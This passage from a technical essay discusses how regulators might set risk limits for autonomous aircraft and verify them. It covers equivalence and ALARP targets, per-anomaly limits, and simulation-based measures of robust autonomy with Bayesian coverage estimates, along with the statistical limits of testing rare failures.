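**Equivalence with crewed aircraft.** SORA's figures are based on the argument that drones should endanger third parties no more than crewed aviation does. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* requires a target "equivalent to the safety level in manned aviation". This target appeals to regulators because the public already tolerates that level of risk, so they don't have to defend a new one.

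The main objection is that an equal death rate per flight hour doesn't mean equal harm. Suppose crewed aircraft spend 10,000 hours a year over a city, and delivery drones eventually spend 10 million. At one death per million hours, the crewed aircraft kill one resident a century and the drones kill ten a year. Residents who put up with the risk from crewed aircraft haven't agreed to that many deaths from drones. It is also unclear which crewed aircraft should set the standard, since airlines have a much better safety record than private light aircraft.

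British safety law uses the principle that risk should be **as low as reasonably practicable**: whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. For example, a $500 parachute might cut a drone's risk from 0.5 deaths per million hours to 0.05. Over 5,000 hours, it would prevent 0.00225 deaths, worth $22,500 at $10 million a life. The drone should therefore have the parachute, even though it already meets SORA's target without one. On a drone that flies over open sea at a thousandth of the risk, the same parachute would be worth only $22.50, so the operator could leave it off.

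The FAA applies a similar idea to *latent failures*, which nobody notices when they occur. A manufacturer must first eliminate the significant ones as far as is practical. For any that remain, one accepted method is to check often enough that the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks is at most one in 1,000. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check every 100 hours. The FAA allows longer intervals if frequent checks would mean complicated work on the flight line, where mechanics are more likely to make mistakes.

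A practicability standard sets no upper limit on risk. If no parachute can slow a very heavy drone, its risk may be as low as practicable and still far too high. Another problem is that the manufacturer usually knows more than the regulator about what an improvement would cost.

**A fixed numerical target** treats every applicant alike, and engineers can design to it. However, it can be far more precise than the evidence that an aircraft meets it. No practical amount of test flying could show directly that an event occurs less than once in a billion flight hours, so compliance depends on calculations, and two teams that assume different failure rates can disagree about whether the same aircraft complies.

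Regulators mix these grounds. SORA justifies its fixed target by equivalence, and the FAA combines fixed figures with a duty to do what is practical. For an autonomous aircraft, the best combination seems to be a fixed ceiling on risk and a duty to reduce risk further where that costs little, because each makes up for the other's main weakness. Equivalence is a sensible basis for the first ceiling, but regulators should lower it if the number of flights grows greatly.

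### Two aircraft with the same record

All the figures above for deaths, collisions and catastrophic failures are *overall* limits, in which a rare problem can make up for a poor response. Two invented aircraft show the effect. Aircraft A has an anomaly once in 1,000 hours and mishandles one in 100 of them, where mishandling means breaching the safety limit. Aircraft B has an anomaly only once in 100,000 hours but mishandles every one. The rate of breaches is

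A: 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per hour

B: 1/100,000 × 1 = 1/100,000 per hour

In a million hours, A has 1,000 anomalies and B has ten, but each breaches the limit about ten times. A separate limit on what happens once an anomaly has occurred, such as the strict condition P(H | a, r) ≤ p*, can distinguish them, but an overall limit can't. If p* were one in 50 and every kind of anomaly were equally likely to make A breach the limit, A would pass and B would fail.

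The case against a separate limit is that the people below are equally safe under either aircraft. B's manufacturer achieved that safety by using excellent parts, which is a legitimate approach. Requiring it to add emergency software for an event that happens once in 100,000 hours would cost money and might introduce new faults.

A badly designed separate limit can also penalize an aircraft for becoming more reliable. Suppose A's manufacturer fits better parts that prevent 900 of the 990 anomalies the aircraft was handling well. A now has 100 anomalies in a million hours and still mishandles ten, so its failure rate per anomaly rises from 1% to 10%, although nobody is in more danger. Applying the limit to each kind of anomaly avoids most of this problem, because eliminating one kind doesn't change the failure rate for the others.

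One argument for the separate limit is that a single event can hit many aircraft at once. Suppose a solar storm disrupts satellite navigation for a fleet of 200. If this is a typical anomaly for each type, a fleet of A would have about two breaches and a fleet of B would have 200. The long-run averages are the same, but the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021), a set of slides on rocket launches, notes that society is often less tolerant of one event with ten casualties than of ten events with one each.

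Evidence about B also comes too late. In its first 10,000 hours, A will have had about ten anomalies for engineers to study. B has about a 90% chance of having had none, so its record will look perfect until the first anomaly shows that it can't handle one. And B's safety depends entirely on one very small failure rate, which its manufacturer has had few chances to check.

### Existing limits on the response

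US rules for rocket launches, published in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), already include a limit of this kind. An operator must protect uncontrolled areas against events with severe consequences. It can do this by using flight abort or by showing that no reasonably foreseeable failure mode, in any significant period of flight, would cause more than 0.001 *conditional expected casualties* (the average number of casualties if that failure occurs). Because this cap applies to each failure mode separately, it is very close to the strict condition.

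A cap on expected casualties is stricter than the same cap on the probability of harm when one crash can hurt many people. If a failure has a one in 5,000 chance of injuring 20 people, the probability of harm is 0.0002, well below the cap of 0.001, but the expected casualties are 0.004, four times the cap.

The rule also has an option for B. An operator can avoid the cap and the need for flight abort if the vehicle has enough demonstrated reliability. A prediction that the rocket will hardly ever fail isn't enough. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) describes an acceptable way to demonstrate reliability.

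Airliners gained a comparable limit in 2024. Suppose a backup valve can fail without anyone noticing, and the aircraft crashes if the main valve then fails too. If the backup is broken 0.1% of the time and the main valve fails once in a million hours, the crash rate is one in a billion hours. The rate is the same if the backup is broken one millionth of the time and the main valve fails once in 1,000 hours. But in the second design, an aircraft with a broken backup has a one in 1,000 chance of crashing each hour it flies.

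According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), earlier rules didn't prevent the agency from certifying an aircraft with a latent failure that could combine with another to cause a catastrophe. The new rule keeps the overall limit and adds limits on the probability of the latent failure and on the risk that remains once it is present. The second valve design would exceed the limit on remaining risk.

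These precedents support both kinds of limit. A limit on the response alone would be too weak, since an aircraft with an anomaly every hour could handle each one as well as A does and still breach the safety limit once in 100 hours. An overall limit alone would permit B. For very rare anomalies, a regulator could allow a higher p*, as long as the manufacturer has shown that they are rare.

### Which limit should give way first

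An aircraft in trouble may be unable to stay within all its limits. The "aviate, navigate, communicate" ranking that Perez and colleagues use puts six of them in descending order of priority:

1. Stay inside the flight envelope, the range of speeds and loads that the airframe can bear.
2. Keep clear of other aircraft.
3. Remain able to land.
4. Reach the required place at the required time.
5. Obey airspace boundaries.
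6. Keep up communications.

When two limits conflict, the aircraft should break the lower-priority one. For example, a drone in a gust should leave its survey line rather than bank so steeply that it stalls. Taken literally, the rule that lower limits give way first would also require a stalling aircraft to start by breaking its radio rules, even if that did nothing to stop the stall.

In strong wind, the surf aircraft strayed from its path before it exceeded its bank limit, but in still air with a faulty left aileron, it was more likely to exceed the bank limit. It kept its bank angle within limits with an estimated probability of 0.892 and its horizontal position with a probability of 0.975. By these estimates, on at least 8% of such flights it broke the bank limit while staying within five metres horizontally of its path. The pattern was similar but weaker for the right aileron. Chance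 may account for some of this, and the aircraft may have broken its height limit first, but a regulator would want to look at those flights individually. The problem does not show in the separate totals for bank angle and position, 0.97 and 0.76.

The ranking comes from crewed flying, where keeping the aircraft in the air also keeps the pilot alive. With no one on board, keeping the aircraft in the air can conflict with protecting people. A drone that ends its flight over an empty field to avoid drifting over a crowd gives up the first item on the list, which may be the right choice. The ranking therefore works best as a guide to controlling the aircraft, with the limit on harm to people taking priority over all six items.

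### Whether the limit may loosen in an emergency

Performance limits can reasonably change in an emergency. Perez and colleagues suggest that they may depend on whether the flight is normal, abnormal or in an emergency, and the FAA also includes changes to the normal operating envelope that are part of emergency procedures. For example, letting the surf aircraft bank at 60 degrees instead of 30 would cut its turning radius from 159 metres to 53, which could keep it away from a crowded pier. But a level turn at 60 degrees also doubles the load on the wings, so the looser limit would be a bad idea if a wing were damaged.

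A limit on harm is harder to loosen, because it protects people who gain nothing from the change. But the hourly limit for normal flight can't simply carry over either. Almost any serious fault pushes the risk above it for a few minutes, so no aircraft would ever qualify. A regulator can solve this by dividing up the overall limit in advance:

L ≥ N + Σ f(a) · P(H | a, r)

Here L is the overall limit per flight hour, N is the risk from normal flight, and f(a) is the hourly rate of anomaly a. Suppose L is one in a million, normal flight accounts for half of it, and anomalies occur once in 1,000 hours. The average risk of harm per anomaly can then be as high as one in 2,000. If the drone takes six minutes to land after the anomaly, its risk during those minutes is equivalent to one in 200 per hour, which is 5,000 times the overall limit, although the average over all flights still meets it.

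The permitted risk can be much higher after an anomaly, provided the regulator sets the limit before the flight. Letting the software relax the limit whenever it declares an emergency would be dangerous. If only 9% of alarms are real, as with the monitor for rare anomalies, most aircraft flying under the relaxed limit would have nothing wrong with them.

Sometimes no option is safe enough. Suppose the highest acceptable risk of harm is one in 2,000, and a damaged drone has two options, with risks of one in 250 and one in 50. Software that only rejects options above the limit would reject both and might carry on as before, which could be worse than either. It also needs an instruction to take the option with the lowest risk of harm when none is acceptable.

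The regulator should count an outcome below the minimum acceptable level of safety as a breach, even if the software made the best choice available. If a drone loses power at 20 metres over a busy street with nowhere to land, the mistake may have been planning a route there at that height. Operators would have less reason to change such routes if these cases didn't count against them.

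## Measuring robust autonomy by simulation

To check an aircraft against a limit on risk, a regulator needs an estimate of how often it would breach that limit. Flying it until enough things go wrong to make that estimate would be slow and dangerous. In 2012, Perez and colleagues proposed testing the aircraft's control system in many simulated missions with faults and bad weather, and counting how often it stays within set limits.

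### How the method works

The testers first choose *performance indices*, such as bank angle or distance from the planned path, and set an acceptable range for each. A flight succeeds on an index only if the index stays in its range for the whole mission, so even one second outside the range counts as a failure.

Next, the testers list weather states W and faults F and give each a probability. They take the weather probabilities from records for the place and season, and the fault probabilities from component failure rates. The list of faults includes F₀, the case with no fault.

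The testers then connect the aircraft's real control computer to a simulator, which is called *hardware-in-the-loop* simulation. The simulator sends the computer made-up sensor readings and calculates how the aircraft would respond to the computer's commands. The Norwegian company Marine Cybernetics already tested ships' positioning and power systems this way.

For each combination of weather and fault, the testers run many missions and estimate the *coverage*, which is the probability that an index stays in its range given that combination. Finally, they average the coverages:

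P(S) = Σⱼ Σₖ P(S | Wⱼ, Fₖ) · P(Wⱼ) · P(Fₖ)

Here S is the event that the index stays in its range for the whole mission. Perez and colleagues call P(S) a *measure of robust autonomy*. Each index has its own measure, so an aircraft receives several scores.

The idea of coverage is older. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes how to estimate it by deliberately injecting faults, and how to combine the result with how often faults occur. Perez and colleagues cite *Coverage in fault-tolerant control* (Wu, 2004), in which coverage depends on the quality of both diagnosis and control, and better coverage never makes the whole system less reliable.

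Wu's *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems* defines coverage as the probability that a system recovers, given that a fault has occurred. Coverage can matter more than the number of spare parts. In one flight control system, the estimated probability of losing control was about one in 10 billion if the system recovered from all damage to a control surface, but about one in a million if it recovered from 85% of such damage.

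Wu also derives an approximation for a group of n identical parts, each with failure rate λ, on a mission of length T:

P(system failure) ≈ nλT(1 − c)

where c is the coverage of the first failure. Suppose four computers each fail once in 10,000 hours, and any one of them can do the job. If recovery always worked, the chance of losing all four in an hour would be about one in 10 quadrillion. With a coverage of 0.992, one of Wu's values, the chance of system failure is about 3.2 in a million, because the system sometimes mishandles the first failure while three good computers remain.

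Wu found that the aircraft was slightly more reliable with three of these computers than with four. The formula gives the same result. Wu's coverage for three computers is 0.99, so the chance of failure is about 3.0 in a million. Coverage is a little worse than with four, but there are fewer computers to fail.

### From a count to a probability

Suppose the control system succeeds in R of N simulated missions. The obvious estimate of its success rate is R/N, but Perez and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate instead. They call the unknown true success rate θ and begin by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the tests, the probability density of θ is

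p(θ | data) = (N + 1)! / (R! (N − R)!) · θᴿ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᴿ

The probability that the next mission succeeds is the average of θ over this distribution:

∫₀¹ θ p(θ | data) dθ = (R + 1) / (N + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With 90 successes in 100 runs, the estimate is 91/102, or 0.892, and with no runs it is one half.

The estimate is for a single mission and is easily misused for a longer series. After 100 successes in 100 runs, the next mission succeeds with probability 0.990. The probability that the next hundred missions all succeed is 101/201, or 0.50, which comes from averaging over θ. Raising the single-mission estimate to the hundredth power gives 0.990¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, which is too low because it ignores that all hundred missions share the same unknown θ.

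### The surf aircraft's results

Perez and colleagues demonstrated the method on the 28-kilogram aircraft that monitors surf conditions. They simulated its approach to the landing area in winds of 0, 10 and 20 knots, which they assigned probabilities of 0.09, 0.64 and 0.27. In each flight, either all four servos worked or one failed at a random time. They simulated 100 flights for each of the 15 combinations of wind and servo condition. Although the method requires real control hardware, they describe the example only as a test in simulation.

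The table gives their six measures. Its last two columns, which separate flights with and without a servo fault, are calculated from their coverage figures.

| Index | Acceptable range | Measure | No fault | Servo fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank angle** | Within 60° | 0.9737 | 0.982 | 0.947 |
| **Load factor** (lift divided by weight) | Within 3.5 | 0.9737 | 0.982 | 0.947 |
| **Angle of attack** (between the wing and the oncoming air) | Within 11.5° | 0.9806 | 0.982 | 0.976 |
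| **Airspeed** | Below 30 m/s | 0.9820 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| **Horizontal position error** | Within 5 m | 0.7600 | 0.813 | 0.590 |
| **Vertical position error** | Within 5 m | 0.8208 | 0.840 | 0.759 |

The aircraft rarely lost control of its attitude or speed, but it often strayed from its path. For horizontal position, the coverages were:

| Wind | No fault | Right aileron | Left aileron | Right elevator | Left elevator |
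|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 knots** | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| **10 knots** | 0.845 | 0.803 | 0.794 | 0.705 | 0.784 |
| **20 knots** | 0.682 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The last row does show a failure of fault handling. But the fault probabilities total only about 24% per mission, so most flights have no fault, and about 59% of the predicted failures to hold horizontal position happen on those flights. Either servos that never failed or software that handled every fault perfectly would raise the measure only from 0.76 to 0.81. To raise it further, the designers would have to improve the healthy aircraft's performance in wind or relax the five-metre tolerance.

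If the simulated servos failed at a more realistic, lower rate, the measure would depend even less on how well the software handles faults. With faults a hundred times rarer, the measure would be 0.81 whether the software handled them perfectly or as badly as it does now. Aircraft B, which rarely has an anomaly but mishandles every one, could therefore score well.

Perez and colleagues wanted to shorten the 12-second average delay in handling a fault before fitting better servos. That order is plausible, since a sideways drift of only 0.42 metres a second uses up the five metres in 12 seconds, and a 20-knot wind blows at about 10 metres a second.

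However, an average delay doesn't prove that the delay caused the failures, and the papers report no runs with a shorter one. A direct test would be to repeat the fault flights and tell the controller immediately which servo had failed. If coverage in a 20-knot wind stayed near 0.018, faster detection wouldn't help, because the aircraft couldn't hold its path on three working servos.

### What a hundred runs can show

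With 100 runs for each combination, no estimate can exceed 101/102, or 0.990, however good the aircraft is. If a regulator required 0.999, each combination would need at least 998 runs without a failure, for a total of 14,970 runs across all 15. Real hardware runs in real time, so if each approach took four minutes, the tests would last about 1,000 hours. To save time, Perez and colleagues suggest testing take-off, climb, landing and other phases of flight in parallel.

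The published coverages don't quite fit the formula. The highest value, 0.9820, appears for every index, but the formula gives 0.9804 for 99 successes in 100 runs and 0.9902 for 100. The published value probably represents 100 successes. One case with this value is bank angle with no fault in a 10-knot wind, and the paper's graph of p(θ | data) for that case has a vertical scale that runs to 150. That scale suits the curve for 100 successes, which would peak at about 101, better than the curve for 99, which would peak at about 37. Similarly, 0.018 is exactly 1 − 0.982 and probably represents no successes. Correcting these values would change each of the six measures by less than 0.01.

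All 15 coverages for airspeed are 0.982, so the aircraft apparently never broke the speed limit in 1,500 flights. Yet the measure implies a chance of nearly 2% that it will do so on the next flight. That 2% comes from assuming that every θ is equally likely at the start, not from anything the aircraft did. Pooling all 1,500 flights would give 0.9993, but this is justified only if wind and faults make no difference to airspeed.

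For the accuracy of a coverage estimate, Perez and colleagues use a standard approximation. With R/N written as θ̂, the true value lies with 95% probability within

θ̂ ± 2 √(θ̂(1 − θ̂) / N)

For 100 runs, the range is widest at θ̂ = 0.5, where it is ±0.1. Halving the range takes four times as many runs. The approximation fails when all 100 runs succeed, because θ̂ is then 1 and the range has zero width, which would imply that the aircraft never fails. The exact distribution gives a 95% probability that θ is above 0.971, so a failure rate of nearly 3% remains possible.

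The same approximation gives an overall measure for horizontal position of about 0.76 ± 0.04. The best way to narrow that range would be to run more flights of the healthy aircraft in a 10-knot wind, since nearly half of all missions are of that kind. However, those flights would not show how the aircraft copes with faults.

### How many runs a rare failure needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the testers need enough clean runs to make this chance 5% or less:

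(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

To show that the failure probability is below one in 100, testers need 299 runs without a failure. They need 2,995 for a limit of one in 1,000 and about 3 million for one in a million. If one run fails, they can still reach the same conclusion, but they need about 4.7/p runs in total, where p is the limit.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, makes the classic argument that testing software for long enough to measure very high reliability is infeasible. It considers software that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this requirement would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait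 to 114 years.

One shortcut Butler and Finelli considered is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. At that rate of improvement, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

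Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system received one input a month and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be 16 days. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers have little idle time to skip.

Relying on several versions of the software written by separate teams is also unsafe. Engineers usually calculate the versions' combined reliability by assuming that they fail independently. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

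A long test can miss such a link between failures. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of three versions of a program fails once every 10,000 hours, and two fail together once every 100,000 hours. A one-year test would probably contain no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate of about three in 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

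These arguments show that testing cannot prove the one-in-a-billion figure for airliners. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". But modest reliability is enough for some drones. For the drone over farmland that is allowed to lose control once in 1,000 hours, 3,000 simulated hours without a loss of control would be enough, and 18 simulators could run them in a week.

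Deliberately simulating faults extends the range further. Suppose a servo fails once in 10,000 hours, and a regulator allows a resulting breach of the safety limit once in 10 million hours. The aircraft then has to handle 999 of every 1,000 servo failures safely. Testers can show this by simulating 2,995 servo failures without a breach, whereas waiting for that many to happen naturally would take about 30 million hours. They could check the servo's failure rate separately, for example by running 100 servos on a bench for 300 hours each.

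This is the strongest argument for estimating coverage separately from the probability of a fault. Separate estimation works only for faults that testers know how to inject, such as a jammed servo in a simulation, which excludes software bugs that nobody has found.

### Assumptions behind the average

The formula multiplies P(W) by P(F), which assumes that weather and faults are independent, as Perez and colleagues acknowledge. Icing is a counterexample, because ice from cold, wet cloud can jam a control surface or block an airspeed sensor. Strong wind may also make faults more likely by making the servos work harder.

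Suppose servo faults are three times as likely in a 20-knot wind as in lighter winds, but their overall probability is still 24%. A fault would then coincide with the 20-knot wind on about one flight in eight instead of one in fifteen, and the measure for horizontal position would fall from 0.76 to 0.72. Replacing P(F) with P(F | W), the probability of the fault in that weather, accounts for this dependence without any new simulations, but the data needed to estimate P(F | W) are hard to find.

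Faults can also depend on the controller. In the second part of the study of reliability, Wu lists as a peculiarity of fault-tolerant control that failures can depend on control performance. For example, a controller that constantly moves the ailerons to hold a tight path might improve its coverage but make faults more common by wearing out the aileron servos sooner.

The measure assumes that the list of anomalous conditions is complete, but the surf example allows only one servo fault at a time. If the four servos failed independently with the listed probabilities, about 2% of missions would have two or more faults. If all those flights exceeded the bank limit, the measure for bank angle would fall from 0.97 to about 0.955, so the omission isn't negligible.

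The list of winds has gaps too. With a servo fault, coverage for horizontal position is about 0.78 at 10 knots and 0.018 at 20, and the results don't show where between those speeds it drops sharply. If it does so at 12 knots, many of the flights counted as 10-knot flights would fail. Winds above 20 knots have zero probability in the example.

Splitting the mission into phases creates another problem, because faults carry over from one phase to the next. A servo that breaks during the climb is still broken at landing, so testers can't multiply the results for each phase as if every phase began with a healthy aircraft.

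Estimating robustness by simulation assumes that the simulator is accurate. Hardware-in-the-loop testing removes one source of error by running the real software on the real computer, but the wind, wings and sensor readings are still mathematical models. More runs make the estimate more precise without correcting mistakes in those models. If the simulated gusts are too gentle, for example, the estimate will still be wrong after 10,000 runs.

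Comparing the simulator with real flights catches only large errors. Suppose the simulator predicts a success rate of 0.95 but the true rate is 0.85. In a set of 30 test flights, the aircraft would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least 27 times. Since 27 successes would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 0.95, that result would not reveal the error.

If an aircraft holds its bank angle on 97% of flights and its horizontal position on 76%, these separate indices don't show how often it does both on the same flight. Perez and colleagues define a joint measure, the probability that every index stays in its range, but give no value for it in their example. Given the six totals, it must lie between 0.49 and 0.76. Working through the 15 combinations one at a time raises the lower bound to about 0.52.

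Multiplying the six measures gives 0.57, but this assumes that the indices fail independently, which they clearly don't. Bank angle and load factor have the same coverage in all 15 combinations. A level turn at 60 degrees produces a load factor of 2, well below the 3.5 limit, so a turn slightly over the bank limit should not break the load limit. The identical coverage suggests that the same flights broke both limits, perhaps because the aircraft went badly out of control. The testers could find the combined figure without more simulation by counting the runs in which all six indices held.

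**Only continuing counts as success.** Robust autonomy includes the ability to abort, but an aircraft that leaves its planned path to land safely is scored as a failure on position. The surf example tests only whether the controls recover, so it gives no credit for a good abort. Wu sets two thresholds for a flight control system, one for carrying out a normal mission and one for keeping the stability needed to land. Testers could similarly record each flight as completed, safely aborted or in breach of the safety limit. The share of flights in breach would be much closer to the quantity that the definition of robust autonomy limits.

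### Making rare failures common in the simulator

Other simulation methods can estimate small probabilities with far fewer runs than the 3/p rule requires. One is *importance sampling*, in which testers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correct for this. Suppose a severe gust hits one approach in 10,000. The testers put such a gust into 500 of 1,000 runs, and the aircraft fails in 20 of those. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated probability of failing in a severe gust on any given approach is

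20 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.000004

or four in a million. Ordinary sampling would need 250,000 runs to produce even one such failure on average. The 2012 method already uses the idea in a simple form, since 80% of its runs contain a servo fault although only 24% of missions do. The danger is that the testers may exaggerate the wrong condition. If the aircraft actually fails in light wind and low sun, the estimate may look precise and be much too low.

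Another method is *splitting*. The testers run 1,000 approaches, select the 100 that stray furthest from the path, and restart the simulation from the moments when they strayed that far, with new turbulence, until they have another 1,000 runs. Then they select the worst 100 again. After six rounds and roughly 6,000 runs, they have reached events with a probability of about 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

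Splitting requires the testers to save the state of the whole system in mid-flight and restart many copies from it. This is easy with a program but hard with a real control computer, whose internal state the testers may not be able to copy. Splitting also needs some sign that a flight is nearing failure. The drone that mistakes a festival canopy for sand would appear to be flying normally until it had almost landed, so the testers would have little basis for choosing which flights to copy.

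### Recalculating during the mission

The probabilities in the 2012 method stay fixed once testing ends, even if the aircraft meets conditions the testers misjudged. *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that updates its probabilities as it works. It builds on *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), which proposed checks before and during a mission.

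In the 2024 paper, an underwater robot inspects six chains that anchor floating wind turbines. If marine growth hides a chain, the robot can clean it with a water jet. If this fails, the robot can try again or skip the chain. There is also a very small chance of catastrophic damage to the chain or the robot.

The software represents the mission as a *Markov model*, a set of states such as inspecting, cleaning and travelling, with a rate for each possible move between them. It gives uncertain rates a range and calculates a range for the probability of mission failure. A plan is acceptable if that probability is no more than 5% and the expected energy use does not exceed the energy left in the battery. The robot chooses the acceptable plan that cleans the most chains.

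In the simulated mission, the robot had eight possible plans when it reached the third chain, and all were acceptable. Its first attempt at cleaning failed, which used energy and lowered its estimate of how well cleaning works, leaving seven acceptable plans. A second failure left five, and the third attempt succeeded. By the time it reached the last chain, the robot had cleaned three chains, skipped one and found one that didn't need cleaning. Skipping a chain amounts to aborting a small part of the mission, so the robot was repeatedly choosing whether to continue with part of its mission.

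Updating works well for failed cleaning attempts, because they are common enough to learn from. Catastrophic damage is harder, since the robot may never observe it. Zhao and colleagues ask experts only for a few bands of possible damage rates and the probability that the true rate lies in each. After a time t without damage, the upper end of the estimated rate is

λᵤ = max Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢt) θᵢ / Σ e^(−λᵢt) θᵢ

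where θᵢ is the probability that the experts gave to band i, and each λᵢ can be anywhere in its band. This avoids making up a full probability distribution that nobody can justify.

But the formula also limits what the robot can learn. Because each λᵢ can be at the top of its band, λᵤ can never fall below the top of the lowest band, however long the robot works without damage. In the simulation, the top of the experts' lowest band was between one and two in 100 million per unit of time, and that band had a probability of about 88%. No mission could test a rate that low, so the estimate for the worst event depends mostly on the experts' prior beliefs.

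Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these beliefs can be difficult to establish, that building the Markov model takes expertise, and that the computation grows with the number of unknown rates. The robot had 64 plans to check at the first chain and 32 at the second, so each extra chain would roughly double the work at the start. The model also covers only the events its builders included. If a chain broke loose and trapped the robot, the model would have no state for that event and no rate to update.

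## Why certification separates normal from anomalous conditions

Regulators have long approved people and machines separately. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* traces the certification of people to the craft guilds of the twelfth century, and explains that machines needed certificates of their own once they began to take over skilled work. Aviation still keeps the two apart, with a certificate for the aircraft and a licence for the pilot. An autonomous aircraft does both jobs, and the argument for testing it separately in normal and anomalous conditions starts from there:

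1. In crewed aviation, regulators certify the aircraft and license a pilot to handle abnormal situations.
2. In an autonomous aircraft, software handles those situations, so the handling becomes part of the product.
3. Good performance in normal conditions is weak evidence of good performance in anomalous ones.
4. A regulator who certifies the product therefore has to test its behaviour in anomalous conditions separately.

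In practice, the split between aircraft and pilot is only approximate. Airliner manufacturers must consider many failures, including the loss of an engine during take-off. But their safety case usually relies on a pilot to notice the dead engine, choose the right procedure and fly it. As the FAA's treatment of crew errors showed, analysts may simply assume that the crew does this. The aircraft's certificate therefore depends on the pilot's licence, so it can't carry over to an aircraft without a pilot.

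US Navy officials who clear an aircraft for flight certify that it is safe when a qualified pilot uses it, according to *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020). They base that finding on engineering, but qualifying the pilot is largely a matter of trust, because a commanding officer who designates a pilot as fully qualified trusts that pilot's decisions in off-nominal conditions. Costello found no existing method for certifying a vehicle to make those decisions.

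Perez and colleagues similarly argued in 2013 that existing risk assessments for piloted aircraft are of limited use as aircraft make more of their own decisions. They proposed assessing such aircraft in both nominal and anomalous scenarios.

### Why good normal flying proves little

The software that handles an emergency may hardly run during a normal flight. For example, a delivery drone might have a program that searches for a landing site only after an alarm. Its makers would learn nothing about that program from ten thousand deliveries without an alarm.

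Even a record that includes a few anomalies is weak evidence. Suppose that anomalies occur on one flight in 1,000. A good design handles all of them, a poor design mishandles half, and a regulator initially thinks either design equally likely. The poor design has a 61% chance of completing 1,000 flights without a breach, so such a record raises the probability that the design is good only from 50% to 62%. If testers instead inject ten anomalies and the drone handles them all, the probability rises to 99.9%, because the poor design would do that only about once in 1,000 attempts.

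The system in Costello's flight tests was designed to land a helicopter by itself in a confined area, a job the Navy reserves for qualified pilots. In one trial, testers drove a golf cart into the landing zone to check whether the helicopter would break off its approach. The system could complete the task under controlled conditions, but not under conditions its designers hadn't anticipated, where a pilot would use judgement.

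That result supports the claim that success under normal conditions doesn't carry over to anomalous ones, but it doesn't show that the helicopter was dangerous, because failing to complete a landing may be what a safe system should do.

Performance in normal flight is some evidence of how an aircraft will perform under anomalous conditions. The controller that steadies an aircraft in gusts also steadies it after a minor fault, and an aircraft that drifts off course in good weather is unlikely to do better with a broken servo. Poor performance in normal flight is therefore a good reason to refuse approval, though performing well there isn't enough to grant it.

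### What an examiner looks for

Perez and colleagues modelled their proposal on the test for a pilot's licence. Before the test, candidates go through long training that establishes what is expected of them and drills their responses. The examiner then looks for several things:

- The candidate can make decisions while the situation changes quickly and perhaps gets worse.
- The candidate manoeuvres in a way that makes a good outcome as likely as possible, without exceeding the aircraft's limits.
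- The candidate follows the procedures that instructors teach as best practice.
- The candidate keeps height, speed, position and engine settings within stated tolerances.
- The candidate obeys the rules.

None of these requires every simulated emergency to end well. If an engine fails at low height over a suburb, the best response might give a 60% chance of a safe landing and a poor one 30%. An examiner who judged candidates by the outcome of a single attempt would then fail 40% of those who chose the best response and pass 30% of those who chose the poor one. Judging whether the action followed good practice and improved the odds is much fairer.

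With software, testers can repeat the emergency. Over 100 simulated engine failures, the good response would succeed about 60 times and the poor one about 30, so testers would rarely confuse them. They would still need to know that 60 is about the best anyone can do. They could find out by putting experienced pilots through the same emergencies in the same simulator.

Under the approach Perez and colleagues propose, a regulator would check only that the software's decisions keep the aircraft within the agreed measures and practices. The software wouldn't have to find the best possible action, and they expect that many different solutions could comply. This is sensible, because even two expert pilots may choose different landing fields.

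But the comparison with a licence sets a lower standard than the 2013 definition of robust autonomy. A candidate who does everything right and still crashes in the simulator can pass the licence test. Under the 2013 definition, breaching the safety limit is a failure even if nothing better was possible. The two standards are compatible if the licence-style test applies to the decision-maker and the safety limit applies to the whole operation, including the choice of route and the quality of the engine.

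### Does a short test work for software?

A flying test may last an hour or two and include only a handful of emergencies. It works partly because people share abilities that nobody needs to test. An examiner who sees a candidate choose an empty field to land in can assume that the candidate would also avoid a field full of cows or people, because candidates understand what a crowd is and want to survive.

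Software may share none of this with a pilot. A landing program could choose the right field in ten tests and the wrong one in the eleventh because the sun was lower. The drone that mistook a festival canopy for open sand would have passed any test on ordinary beaches. Such a flaw also affects more aircraft than a pilot's would, because every drone with the same software has it.

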